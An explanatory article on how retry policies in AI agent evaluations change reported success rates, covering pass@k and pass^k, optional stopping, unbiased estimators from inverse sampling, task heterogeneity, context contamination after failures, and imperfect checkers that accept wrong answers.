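# How agent retry policies inflate reported success in AI evaluations and tasks

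## Attempts, retries and what a success rate claims

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools, read the results, and edit files or databases until it finishes a task or quits. Developers and researchers test agents on sets of tasks and usually publish a single success rate. An agent may fail a task and then solve it an hour later even though nothing has changed, so the success rate depends on how many tries each task gets and which try counts.

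An evaluator can correctly report three different success rates for an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at every task in a set and gets three tries at each. The rate for a single attempt is 50%. If a task counts as solved when any of the three tries succeeds, the rate is 87.5%, since the agent fails three times in a row one time in eight. If all three tries must succeed, the rate is 12.5%.

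An *attempt* here is one try at a task, from a fresh start or after an earlier failure. It is also called a run, rollout or trial. Harbor, evaluation software from the team behind the Terminal-Bench benchmark, uses "trial". The *harness* is the software that gives the agent its tasks, runs it, and records and scores the result. Much of the literature also uses "harness" for the software wrapped around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first an "evaluation harness" and the second an "agent harness", and treats the agent harness as part of what is being tested.

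The *checker* decides whether an attempt succeeded. For a coding task it is usually a suite of tests; for other tasks it may be a second language model acting as judge, or the agent itself. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one state that a correct outcome would leave. A *retry policy* is the rule for when to repeat a failed or interrupted attempt, how often, and which attempt to keep. The *target quantity* is the number that the evaluators want to estimate, such as the chance of success on one attempt.

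### Counting successes

Suppose an agent makes n separate attempts at each task, and c of them succeed on a given task. Three measures follow.

- pass@1 = the average over tasks of c / n
- pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. C(n − c, k) is the number of those picks that contain only failures, and C(c, k) is the number that contain only successes. So pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all k succeed.

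If an agent attempts one task five times and succeeds three times, its pass@1 is 60%. The five attempts form ten possible pairs. Nine include at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%, and three include two successes, so pass^2 is 30%.

Using powers of the 60% success rate and 40% failure rate, instead of counting, gives 1 − 0.4² = 84% for pass@2 and 0.6² = 36% for pass^2. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this shortcut is biased for pass@k. Noise in the estimated rate makes the shortcut too low on average for pass@k and too high for pass^k, because the powers curve upward. Both versions of pass^k are still in use, and Schmid (2025) defines it with the shortcut, as (c/n)^k, in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*. The choice matters with five attempts, but barely matters in Schmid's own example of an agent with 70 successes in 100 attempts (34.3%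 against 33.9% for k = 3).

The "any of k" idea came from program synthesis, where candidate programs are easy to test automatically. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated pseudocode into working programs and raised the success rate from 25.6% to 44.7% by searching with a budget of 100 compilations. Chen and colleagues credit that group with pass@k. They added the counting formula and drew 200 samples per problem because running exactly k attempts gave a noisy figure. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in 2024 as the counterpart for work such as customer service. They describe pass@k as a measure of discovering solutions and pass^k as a measure of reliability and consistency.

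An average success rate hides differences between tasks, which the opening example left out. GPT-4o, one of the models that Yao and colleagues tested, solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the eight-attempt figure would have been 2%. The agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. This *task heterogeneity* limits how much retries can change a score. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on all three measures, however many times the harness reruns it.

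The formulas also assume that the attempts are independent draws from an unchanging agent. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a study of how changes to an agent's software affect its scores, states this assumption explicitly. Many retries violate it. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) runs agents in two setups: one picks the best of five separate attempts by validation score, and the other gives the agent several rounds within a single session. In the second setup, the agent can build on its earlier rounds, so later rounds are not independent repeats of the first.

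### Where a retry can sit

The smallest retry happens inside an attempt, when the agent's software asks the model for a response, gets an error or no answer, and asks again. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a software-engineering benchmark for agents that operate a computer, one client sends each request once and another may send it up to ten times, all within a single attempt. *PAST-Bench* (2026) lists the rules for several personal agents that share one model. One agent permits "up to 3 attempts" per call, and another permits "3 retries", which is four attempts. The benchmark adds no retry for a third agent. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) states explicitly that one retry means two submissions.

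These repeats can affect a comparison between agents, even though a dropped connection has little to do with whether an agent could have solved the task. *PAST-Bench* scores a crashed episode as zero and does not rerun it, so one agent may fail a task because of a network fault that another agent's software handles by retrying.

An agent can also judge its own finished work and try again. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does this using checks built without access to the correct answers. It keeps the second attempt only if it scores higher than the first by a set margin. On airline tasks, the success rate rose from 62.0% after the first attempt to 66.0% after the optional second, but on a set of app-based tasks it fell from 90.5% to 89.9%. To an outside observer, each task still looks like a single run of one agent. The 66.0%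 can defensibly be called pass@1 if the second attempt is counted as part of the system, but it is not the first-attempt success rate.

The harness can also discard a whole attempt and start another. The trigger matters most for this kind of retry. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of agents, has an unusually complete retry policy. Each task gets three fresh attempts with no feedback carried over. A rerun may replace an attempt only if an infrastructure fault spoiled it, and every rerun stays in the record. Agent mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures, and a task that never becomes available leaves the evaluation incomplete instead of dropping out of the denominator. Such a rerun is close to *outcome-blind*, meaning its trigger doesn't depend on whether the attempt would have succeeded.

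Other policies treat failures differently. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, reruns empty answers, unparseable answers and hard timeouts, but never wrong answers. Harbor has separate settings for attempts per task (one by default) and retries after errors (none by default), and it excludes agent timeouts from retries unless the user changes the exclusion list. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), unlike *ThunderSync*, scores even a crashed sandbox as a failure.

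Timeouts are the awkward case, since an agent that runs out of time is often stuck. *Handling Errors*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect harness, describes the general worry. If a bug in the agent surfaces only on certain kinds of input, those inputs get "re-rolled" more often and may end up with a higher chance of success. It advises users to check afterwards whether retried samples have different results from the rest.

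The largest unit an experimenter can retry is the whole benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one agent ten times under identical settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The agent solved 23.9% of the issues on average, but single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. An experimenter who published only the best of those ten runs would overstate the average by 2.5 points, and readers would have no way to tell. Bjarnason and colleagues say that most papers compute pass@1 from one run per task.

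Picking the best full run inflates a score far less than picking the best attempt on each task. If the 50% agent runs a set of 500 tasks three times, chance moves the total by only about 2.2 percentage points from run to run (one standard deviation), so the best of the three totals averages roughly 52%. Picking the best of the three attempts on each task raises the average to 87.5% using the same attempts.

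### Stopping when the answer is good

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) informally describes *optional stopping* as "peeking at the results to decide whether to collect more data". Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, traces the term to Joseph Greenwood, a Duke University mathematician who in 1938 was looking for a way to correct the extra-sensory perception experiments of Joseph Rhine's laboratory. Rhine stopped testing each subject once that subject's success rate seemed statistically significant, and then combined the scores across subjects. A modern retry loop does much the same with tasks, stopping work on each one once an attempt passes the checker.

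*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) formally defines a stopping rule as a series of yes-or-no functions, one after each observation, that depend only on the data up to that point. Under this definition, a retry loop with a cap of k attempts stops after attempt j if that attempt succeeded or if j = k.

This stopping rule is one-sided. A researcher who checks a trial early might stop because the results look good or because they look hopeless, but the retry loop stops before its cap only when the agent succeeds. It retries after an unlucky failure but not after a lucky success, so nobody learns whether the agent could succeed again. The 50% agent has four possible histories: success at once (50%), one failure and then a success (25%), two failures and then a success (12.5%), and three failures (12.5%). The first three all count as a solved task, so the agent scores 87.5%. If the loop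 instead stopped at the first failure and counted a task as solved only when the agent succeeded on all three attempts, the same agent would score 12.5%.

Selecting the successful attempt inflates the rate here, and early stopping adds a different problem. An evaluator who always runs three attempts and accepts any success also gets 87.5%, but still has three results per task from which to estimate the 50% single-attempt rate. A loop that quits on success never collects some of those results, and simple estimates from the rest can be biased.

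Shafer uses "optional stopping" for ending a fully planned study early, and "optional continuation" for deciding, after seeing early data, whether and how to gather more. A retry loop with a cap in its configuration file fits "optional stopping". Deciding to rerun a benchmark after seeing a disappointing score is optional continuation, which is harder to correct for because there may be no fixed number of attempts, k, to put into a formula.

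### The question behind the number

The 87.5% figure correctly measures how often the system succeeds within three tries, but it is too high as a measure of how reliable one attempt is. *Inflation* is the gap between the reported number and the quantity its label refers to. If 87.5% is labeled pass@3, the inflation is zero. If it is labeled pass@1, or just "success rate" and readers take that to mean one attempt, the inflation is 37.5 percentage points. A reported rate can also be too low. If a product always retries up to three times against a test that catches every failure, the single-attempt rate of 50% understates how often the product succeeds.

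Clinical researchers define a trial's *estimand* before the trial begins. Training material from ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, explains the term as "what is to be estimated". In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) ask people who test agents to do the same by first specifying what a result should mean. They analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that the reliability of a ranking depends on the chosen target. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (a model plus its surrounding software), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models.

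The same ambiguity applies to retries. A second try built into the agent's own software should count toward the score if a buyer is comparing systems, but it makes models harder to compare if that is what a researcher wants to do. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, names its agents after their models but adds that the surrounding software "is part of what we measure". Some leaderboards are less clear about this, and people disagree over whether agents that make several attempts internally should compete under a single-attempt label.

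Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same behaviour every time. This use of pass@k depends on somebody recognising the success. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is equivalent to letting an oracle who knows the tests pick the best of k samples. One of their models solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick from 100. When they instead picked the sample in which the model had the highest average confidence, it solved 44.5%. A programmer with no tests to run should expect a success rate closer to this last figure.

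Retrying can be good practice even if it reveals little about which agent is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, running each pairing of agent and model 52 times. Discarding runs that broke the task's data rules and keeping the best of three reliably produced a better program than a single run. But when they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

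## The mathematics of stopping at the first success

Take a single task that an agent solves with probability p on any one attempt. Assume for now that attempts are independent and that the checker makes no mistakes. A retry loop with a cap of K attempts ends in failure only when all K fail, which has probability (1 − p)^K, so

- chance of success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The average number of attempts follows from similar reasoning. The loop always makes a first attempt. It makes a second only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − p, and a third only if both of those fail, which has probability (1 − p)². Adding up the chances of reaching each attempt gives

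- expected number of attempts = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(K − 1) = [1 − (1 − p)^K] / p

For the 50% agent with three tries, these come to 87.5% and 1.75 attempts.

How much the loop adds depends on how good the agent already is. With three tries, it adds the most points when the agent's single-try success rate p is about 42%, raising the score to 81%. An agent at 2% gains fewer points, but its score nearly triples, to 5.9%. An agent at 95% gains almost five points, which brings it close to 100%.

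Retries also change the gap between agents' success rates. Two agents with success rates of 50% and 70% on one attempt are 20 points apart, but with up to three attempts the gap shrinks to about 10 points (87.5% against 97.3%). For agents at 5% and 10%, the gap grows from 5 points to about 13.

### Three summaries of one log

Suppose an evaluator runs this loop on a large set of tasks, all with p = 0.5 and K = 3, and logs every attempt. The evaluator can calculate a success rate from that log in at least three natural ways, which give different results.

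The share of tasks solved is 87.5%, as before.

The evaluator could instead divide successes by attempts on each task and then average over tasks. Half of the tasks succeed on the first attempt and get a ratio of 1. A quarter succeed on the second attempt and get 1/2, an eighth succeed on the third and get 1/3, and the last eighth get 0. The average is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.042 = 0.667, or 66.7%. Dividing by attempts only partly corrects for the retries, because first-attempt successes alone contribute the full 50% and every later success adds to that. The average therefore exceeds p for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Removing the cap raises it only to 69.3%.

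The third option is to pool, dividing all successes by all attempts. Each task yields 0.875 successes and 1.75 attempts on average, and 0.875 / 1.75 is exactly 50%. This is a case of Wald's identity. Every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, whatever came before it, so the expected number of successes is p times the expected number of attempts. That holds for any stopping rule that depends only on past results. The whole log is like a long series of tosses of one coin, in which the loop only sets where one task ends and the next begins.

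Wald's identity applies to the two expected totals, not to the ratio of the totals in a particular log. With a finite set of tasks, the pooled ratio is biased slightly upward, by about 0.16 percentage points for 100 tasks in this example. The bias shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Pooling works because every task has the same probability of success. Suppose instead that the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Each solvable task adds one successful attempt to the log, while each impossible task adds three failed ones. The log therefore has one success for every four attempts, a pooled ratio of 25%, although the true average success rate for a single attempt is 50%.

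Real sets of tasks lie between these two extremes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of the tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, for an average of 35%. The last column below adds a three-try loop to this example.

| Summary | Every task at 50% | Half at 100%, half at 0% | Three quarters at 20%, one quarter at 80% |
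|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts only (the true average) | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Tasks solved within three attempts | 87.5% | 50% | 61.4% |
| Successes ÷ attempts on each task, then averaged | 66.7% | 50% | 46.5% |
| All successes ÷ all attempts | 50% | 25% | 28.7% |

The pooled ratio is an average of the tasks' success chances, weighted by the number of attempts each task gets. Hard tasks get up to K attempts and easy ones get about one, so the ratio is too low whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Averaging each task's own ratio weights all tasks equally but brings back the upward bias from stopping on a success. For independent attempts on a large set of tasks, the true rate therefore lies between these two figures.

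The share of first attempts that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the average single-attempt success rate, because every task gets exactly one first attempt, made before any result can influence the loop. This holds however much the tasks vary and whatever the retry policy does afterwards. An evaluator can calculate the share from a log that records only whether each task was solved and how many attempts were made, since a task solved in one attempt is a first-attempt success.

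The price is precision. Milletarì and Kundu treat the tasks as random draws from a larger population and split the variance of the measured average into two parts:

- variance of the average = (variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks and N is the number of attempts at each. Extra attempts shrink only the term that contains N. In their example, the variance between tasks is 0.0675 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.16. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points with one attempt per task and 1.6 with three. The 1.6 figure requires three attempts at every task, but a loop that stops at the first success makes fewer when the first or second attempt succeeds.

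### Stopping at the r-th success

Statisticians studied this problem long before agents existed. One way to estimate a rare frequency is to keep sampling until a fixed number of successes, r, has occurred. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, credits the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane with the first discussion of this rule, now known as inverse sampling. A retry loop without a cap follows this rule with r = 1.

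If the r-th success arrives on attempt n, the obvious estimate of the success rate is r / n, which is too high on average. For a true rate of 50%, the average estimate is 69.3% when r = 1, 61.4% when r = 2, 54.9% when r = 5 and 52.5% when r = 10. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) also warns that the bias may be considerable when the required number of successes is small.

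Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that if attempts stop at the r-th success, after n attempts in total, then (r − 1) / (n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The last attempt is always a success, so the other n − 1 attempts contain exactly r − 1 successes. These can fall in any order, and all orders are equally likely because each has the same number of successes and failures. So for a given n, the chance that the first attempt was a success is (r − 1) / (n − 1). Averaged over all possible values of n, this equals the overall chance that a first attempt succeeds, which is p.

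For example, suppose the second success comes on the fourth attempt. The first success came on attempt one, two or three, so one of the three possible histories begins with a success. The unbiased estimate is 1/3, whereas r / n gives 1/2. Haldane also worked out an approximate variance, r(n − r) / [n²(n − 1)]. Ten successes in twenty attempts give an estimate of 47.4% with a standard error of about 11.5 points.

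Girshick, Mosteller and Savage extended the theory in 1946 to a broad class of stopping rules. Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha (2020), in *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation*, review this work and draw each run as a path on a grid, one step up for a success and one step to the right for a failure. Sampling ends when the path reaches a boundary set by the stopping rule. The rule has to be "closed", meaning that the path reaches the boundary with probability 1. The estimate of p is the number of permitted paths to the end point that begin with a success, divided by the number of all permitted paths to that point. This reduces to successes over attempts when the number of attempts is fixed, and to Haldane's formula under inverse sampling.

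For a retry loop with K = 3, the method gives an estimate of 1 if the first attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. The loop has four possible histories, each ending at its own point on the grid, so there is only one path to each point, and only the path for immediate success begins with a success. No other unbiased estimate exists. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Unbiased estimator* derives the same result for a loop with no cap, as an example of a case where the only unbiased estimator may be useless. That criticism is fair for a single task, because 0 or 1 is a poor estimate of a probability of 0.4. Over several hundred tasks, the average of these estimates is pass@1.

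An evaluator who wants to save attempts and still learn more than this from each task can wait for a second success. Suppose the harness gives each task up to three attempts and stops early only after two successes. Path counting gives these estimates:

- success on the first two attempts: 1
- second success on the third attempt: 1/2
- one success in three attempts: 1/3
- no success: 0

For the 50% agent, these outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 37.5% and 12.5%, and the estimates average 50%. Because each task's estimate is unbiased, their average over a mixed set of tasks is unbiased too, but pooling the attempts across tasks would introduce bias.

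Inverse sampling also has advantages. Mendo notes that when r is at least 3, it can guarantee, under certain conditions, that the estimate is within a chosen factor of the truth at a chosen level of confidence, however rare success is. A fixed number of attempts cannot guarantee this, because it may produce no successes. Tarafdar and colleagues also point out that inverse sampling allows an unbiased estimate of 1/p, the average number of attempts per success, while a fixed number of attempts does not. A log of uncapped loops is therefore a good source for estimating the average number of attempts per success, but a poor one for estimating the probability of success.

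### Why retries add less than the average suggests

People often estimate pass@k by putting the average pass@1 rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. With Milletarì and Kundu's average of 35%, that gives 72.5% for three attempts, but the correct figure is 61.4%.

The difference arises because the agent faces a harder set of tasks on each retry, while its ability stays the same. First attempts succeed on 35% of tasks. These successes are disproportionately easy tasks, so hard tasks make up 92% of those that remain, up from 75% at the start. Second attempts succeed on only 24.6% of the remaining tasks, and third attempts on 21.2% of those still unsolved.

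The correct calculation raises each task's failure rate to the power k before averaging, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026):

- pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of (1 − p)^k

The function (1 − p)^k curves upward, so by Jensen's inequality its average over varied tasks is larger than its value at the average p. The shortcut of using the average p therefore underestimates failures. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies this to repeated security assessments and concludes that replacing varied difficulty with its mean is optimistic, even when the attempts at each task are independent. For two attempts, the shortcut overstates the success rate by exactly the variance of p between tasks. In the 35% example, the shortcut gives 57.75%, the variance is 6.75 points, and the true pass@2 is 51%.

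The gap grows with more attempts and can be large. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) models task difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If the distribution is flat, every success chance p from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average p is 50%, and the chance that all k attempts at a random task fail is 1 / (k + 1). Three attempts then solve 75% of tasks and nine solve 90%. If every task instead had a 50% chance, each further attempt would halve the remaining failures, and nine attempts would solve 99.8% of tasks. With the flat distribution, halving the remaining failures requires roughly doubling the total number of attempts.

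This slow decline is a power law, and *More Bang for the Buck* derives it for any distribution of difficulty that itself follows a power law close to p = 0. At large k, the decline depends on how many tasks the agent solves very rarely. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues saw the effect on real software issues in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), where 250 attempts raised the success rate from 15.9% to 56%. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would solve practically 100% of them.

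*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving. It also shows that pass@k is a weighted average of the share of tasks whose chance of success exceeds each threshold from 0 to 1. All thresholds count equally when k = 1, but when k = 100, half of the weight is on thresholds below 0.7%. At k = 100, a task that the agent solves one time in fifty counts as 87% solved.

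Retries can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and another always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second agent leads 60% to 50% with one attempt per task, but trails 60% to 87.5% with three. *Beyond Pass@k* rules out a reversal when one agent has at least as large a share of tasks above every success-probability threshold as the other.

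It is hard to know which tasks are impossible. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) took problems with a measured success rate of 0% and sampled 128 new answers to each. About 19.5% of the problems got at least one correct answer. A task that an agent has failed on every attempt may have a success probability of zero or of one in a thousand, and a practical number of retries will rarely be enough to determine which.

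### When a failed attempt affects the next one

Up to this point a failed attempt has left no trace. Many agents, however, retry with the failure still in their context, which is the text that the model reads before it acts. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a model of how this could lower the chance of success. An attempt consists of T steps, all of which must go right. Each step goes wrong with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability ε₁ after any failed attempt. The first attempt then succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, and every later one with the lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. This gives

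- chance of success within K attempts = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)]

The formula adds the chance of succeeding on the first attempt to the chance of failing it and then succeeding at least once in the remaining K − 1 attempts. If p₁ equals p₀, it reduces to the usual 1 − (1 − p₀)^K.

Yang fitted the model to two scores from the *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* for Verdent, a commercial coding agent. Its developers reported that it resolved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would resolve 98.6% of the issues. Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to contamination. Setting p₀ to 0.761 and solving for p₁ gives 0.113, so on this reading a single failure cuts the agent's chance of success from 76.1% to 11.3%. Yang also calculates that the error rate per step rises by a factor of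 7.1, assuming eight steps per attempt.

Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001. This fit is not evidence for the model, because a model with two adjustable parameters can nearly always match two scores.

Differences between tasks could explain the same scores equally well. Suppose the agent has a 93.7% chance of success on each attempt at 81.2% of the issues and no chance at the rest. One attempt then resolves 0.812 × 0.937 = 76.1% of all issues. Three attempts resolve nearly every solvable issue, or about 81.2% of the total. In this example, attempts at the same issue are independent, so a failure does not reduce the chance of success on a later attempt.

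A score for two attempts would distinguish these particular versions, since contamination predicts 78.8% and the split into solvable and impossible issues predicts 80.9%. But it would not distinguish contamination from differences in task difficulty in general. Yang's formula is equivalent to 1 − w(1 − p₁)^K, where w = (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁). This is also the success rate of an agent that makes independent attempts, always solves a share 1 − w of the tasks, and has a chance p₁ of solving each of the others per attempt. For Verdent's scores, the agent would always solve 73.1% of the issues and have an 11.3% chance per attempt on each of the remaining 26.9%. Both explanations predict the same score for every K, so even a very long pass@k curve would not show which is correct.

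Verdent's description also doesn't specify whether a failed attempt stays in the agent's context, as Yang assumes it does. It defines the three-attempt score as "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and mentions developers who work through "iterative trials and rollbacks".

Yang's paper also contains evidence that unequal difficulty can produce gaps of this size. It lists two other coding agents that made five fresh attempts at each issue, with nothing carried over. USEagent's success rate rose from 33.2% with one attempt to 49.5% with five, and OpenHands's rose from 26.8% to 44.1%. If attempts were independent and every issue had the average success rate, the five-attempt figures would be 86.7% and 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps of 37 and 35 points, about twice Verdent's, to task difficulty. The same cause could easily account for all of Verdent's 17.4 points.

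If attempts are independent and each task's chance of success stays fixed, the success rate among unsolved tasks can only fall or stay level from one attempt to the next, because the easier tasks tend to be solved first. A falling rate is therefore ambiguous, but a rise too large to be chance means that something has changed, perhaps because the agent learned from an error message.

To tell contamination apart from difficulty, an experiment has to change the context and keep the tasks the same. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, ran one on six language models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model chose among four possible next tool calls, one of which had just failed. Including the failed call and its error message in the context raised the probability of choosing that call again from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from the text of the call itself,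 since 83% of it remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. So a kind of contamination exists, at least in models far smaller than those behind current coding agents.

When Gumaan's harness cleared the context by deleting the failed attempt and started again, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common and task success stayed the same. A model that always picks its most probable output will do the same thing again in the same context, so a clean restart copies the previous attempt, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, which assumes independent attempts, does not apply. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

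Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, cleared a coding agent's conversation while keeping its edits to the files. This changed the agent's behaviour but did not improve its success, which counts against the idea that old conversation was the main thing limiting its success. The study covered only 19 selected issues from one software project, SymPy, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

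Jain and Vedam also deal with a dependence that remains even when every restart is clean. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K assumes that each attempt has its full chance p of success, but attempts that share a budget may each be too short to reach it. Let F(c) be the chance that an attempt succeeds within c calls to the model. Splitting a budget of 2c calls into two attempts gives a success rate of 1 − [1 − F(c)]², while one long attempt gives F(2c). An agent that always needs eleven calls succeeds with a single budget of twenty but fails with two budgets of ten. If each attempt instead has a 50% chance of succeeding within ten calls and otherwise never succeeds, the split raises the success rate from 50% to 75%.

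Whether to restart an unfinished attempt depends on when successes tend to occur, which varies between models. In Jain and Vedam's analysis of coding runs with a budget of 30 calls, restarting unfinished attempts after 16 calls raised one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but that gain came entirely from one failed attempt at one task. The same kind of restart lowered another model's success rate by 42.29 points.

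## Retrying until an imperfect checker accepts the answer

The calculations above assume a checker that makes no mistakes. Real checkers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones, at rates that need names:

- sensitivity, a = the chance that the checker accepts a right answer
- false-acceptance rate, b = the chance that it accepts a wrong answer

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, attempts are independent, and the loop stops at the checker's first yes. An attempt is right and accepted with probability pa, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. This gives

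- share of accepted answers that are right = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If the loop reaches a fourth attempt, that attempt has the same p, a and b as the first, so an answer accepted there is exactly as likely to be right. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. If s = pa + (1 − p)b is the chance of acceptance on any one attempt, then

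- accepted rate within K attempts = 1 − (1 − s)^K
- rate of right answers within K attempts = (pa / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^K]

Suppose an agent gets the right answer on 30% of attempts (p = 0.3), and the checker accepts 95% of right answers (a = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1). About 80% of the accepted answers are then right, regardless of the cap on attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted | Accepted and right | Overstatement |
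|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 28.5% | 7.0 points |
| 2 | 58.4% | 46.9% | 11.5 points |
| 5 | 88.8% | 71.3% | 17.5 points |
| No cap | 100% | 80.3% | 19.7 points |

Allowing five attempts instead of one raises the share of tasks on which this agent delivers a right answer from 28.5% to 71.3%. But the accepted rate overstates the success rate by more after five attempts than after one. After five attempts, the accepted rate is 88.8%, which is even higher than the 83.2% success rate the agent would reach with a perfect checker.

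The share of accepted answers that are right depends on a and b only through their ratio, b / a. If a equals b, the checker is guessing, and accepted answers are right no more often than a single unchecked attempt. If b is zero, every accepted answer is right, and lowering a only increases the number of attempts needed.

### Why hard tasks supply most of the errors

The share of accepted answers that are right stays constant only if every task has the same p and b. Suppose instead that the agent always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the other 70%, with the same checker. With one attempt per task, the figures are the same as before: the checker accepts an answer on 35.5% of tasks, and the accepted answer is right on 28.5%. With up to five attempts, the checker accepts an answer on 58.7% of tasks, but the accepted answer is right on only 30%. This is because five attempts at a task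 the agent never solves have a 41% chance of producing a false acceptance. Of the 23 points that retrying adds to the acceptance rate, fewer than two come from right answers.

A less extreme case comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They modelled Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on short programming problems. In their model 58% of the problems are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The checker accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results, with the middle three columns as percentages of all problems:

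| Attempt | Problems still open | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of this attempt's acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |

By the third attempt, 97% of the remaining problems are hard, and the checker accepts more wrong programs than right ones. Over the three attempts, hard problems account for 90% of the false acceptances.

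The false-acceptance rate also varies between tasks, and a weak test distorts results most on tasks the agent usually fails. Suppose a test accepts half of all wrong answers and 95% of right ones. If the agent solves the task 95% of the time, fewer than 3% of accepted answers are wrong, because there are few wrong answers to accept. If the agent solves it 5% of the time, 91% of accepted answers are wrong.

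### The ceiling on resampling

Stroebl and colleagues were responding to the hope that a weak model could match a strong one if given enough attempts. Experiments by Brown and colleagues had lent this some support. Five attempts per issue with a cheap DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue version of the benchmark. One attempt per issue resolved 24.0% with GPT-4o and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each cost more than three times as much in total as the five DeepSeek attempts. But the experiments used the same tests to check answers and to score the final results, so any wrong answer that passed the tests was counted as a success.

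Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, as the checker. They then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine whether the accepted programs were correct. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut decimals down to whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite.

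Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, which limits how much retrying can help them. If a weak model's accepted answers are right less often than a strong model's single attempts, the weak model cannot catch up with any number of retries. Several of the tested models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate for this reason.

They also asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong answers do harm. A right answer earned 1 point, no answer earned 0, and an accepted wrong answer lost between 0 and 8 points. With a penalty of 4 points, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even though computation carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. This is because later attempts bring fewer right answers for each wrong one, as the table above shows. If a wrong answer loses as many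 points as a right one earns, the Llama model should stop after two attempts, and if it loses ten times as many, the model should not start.

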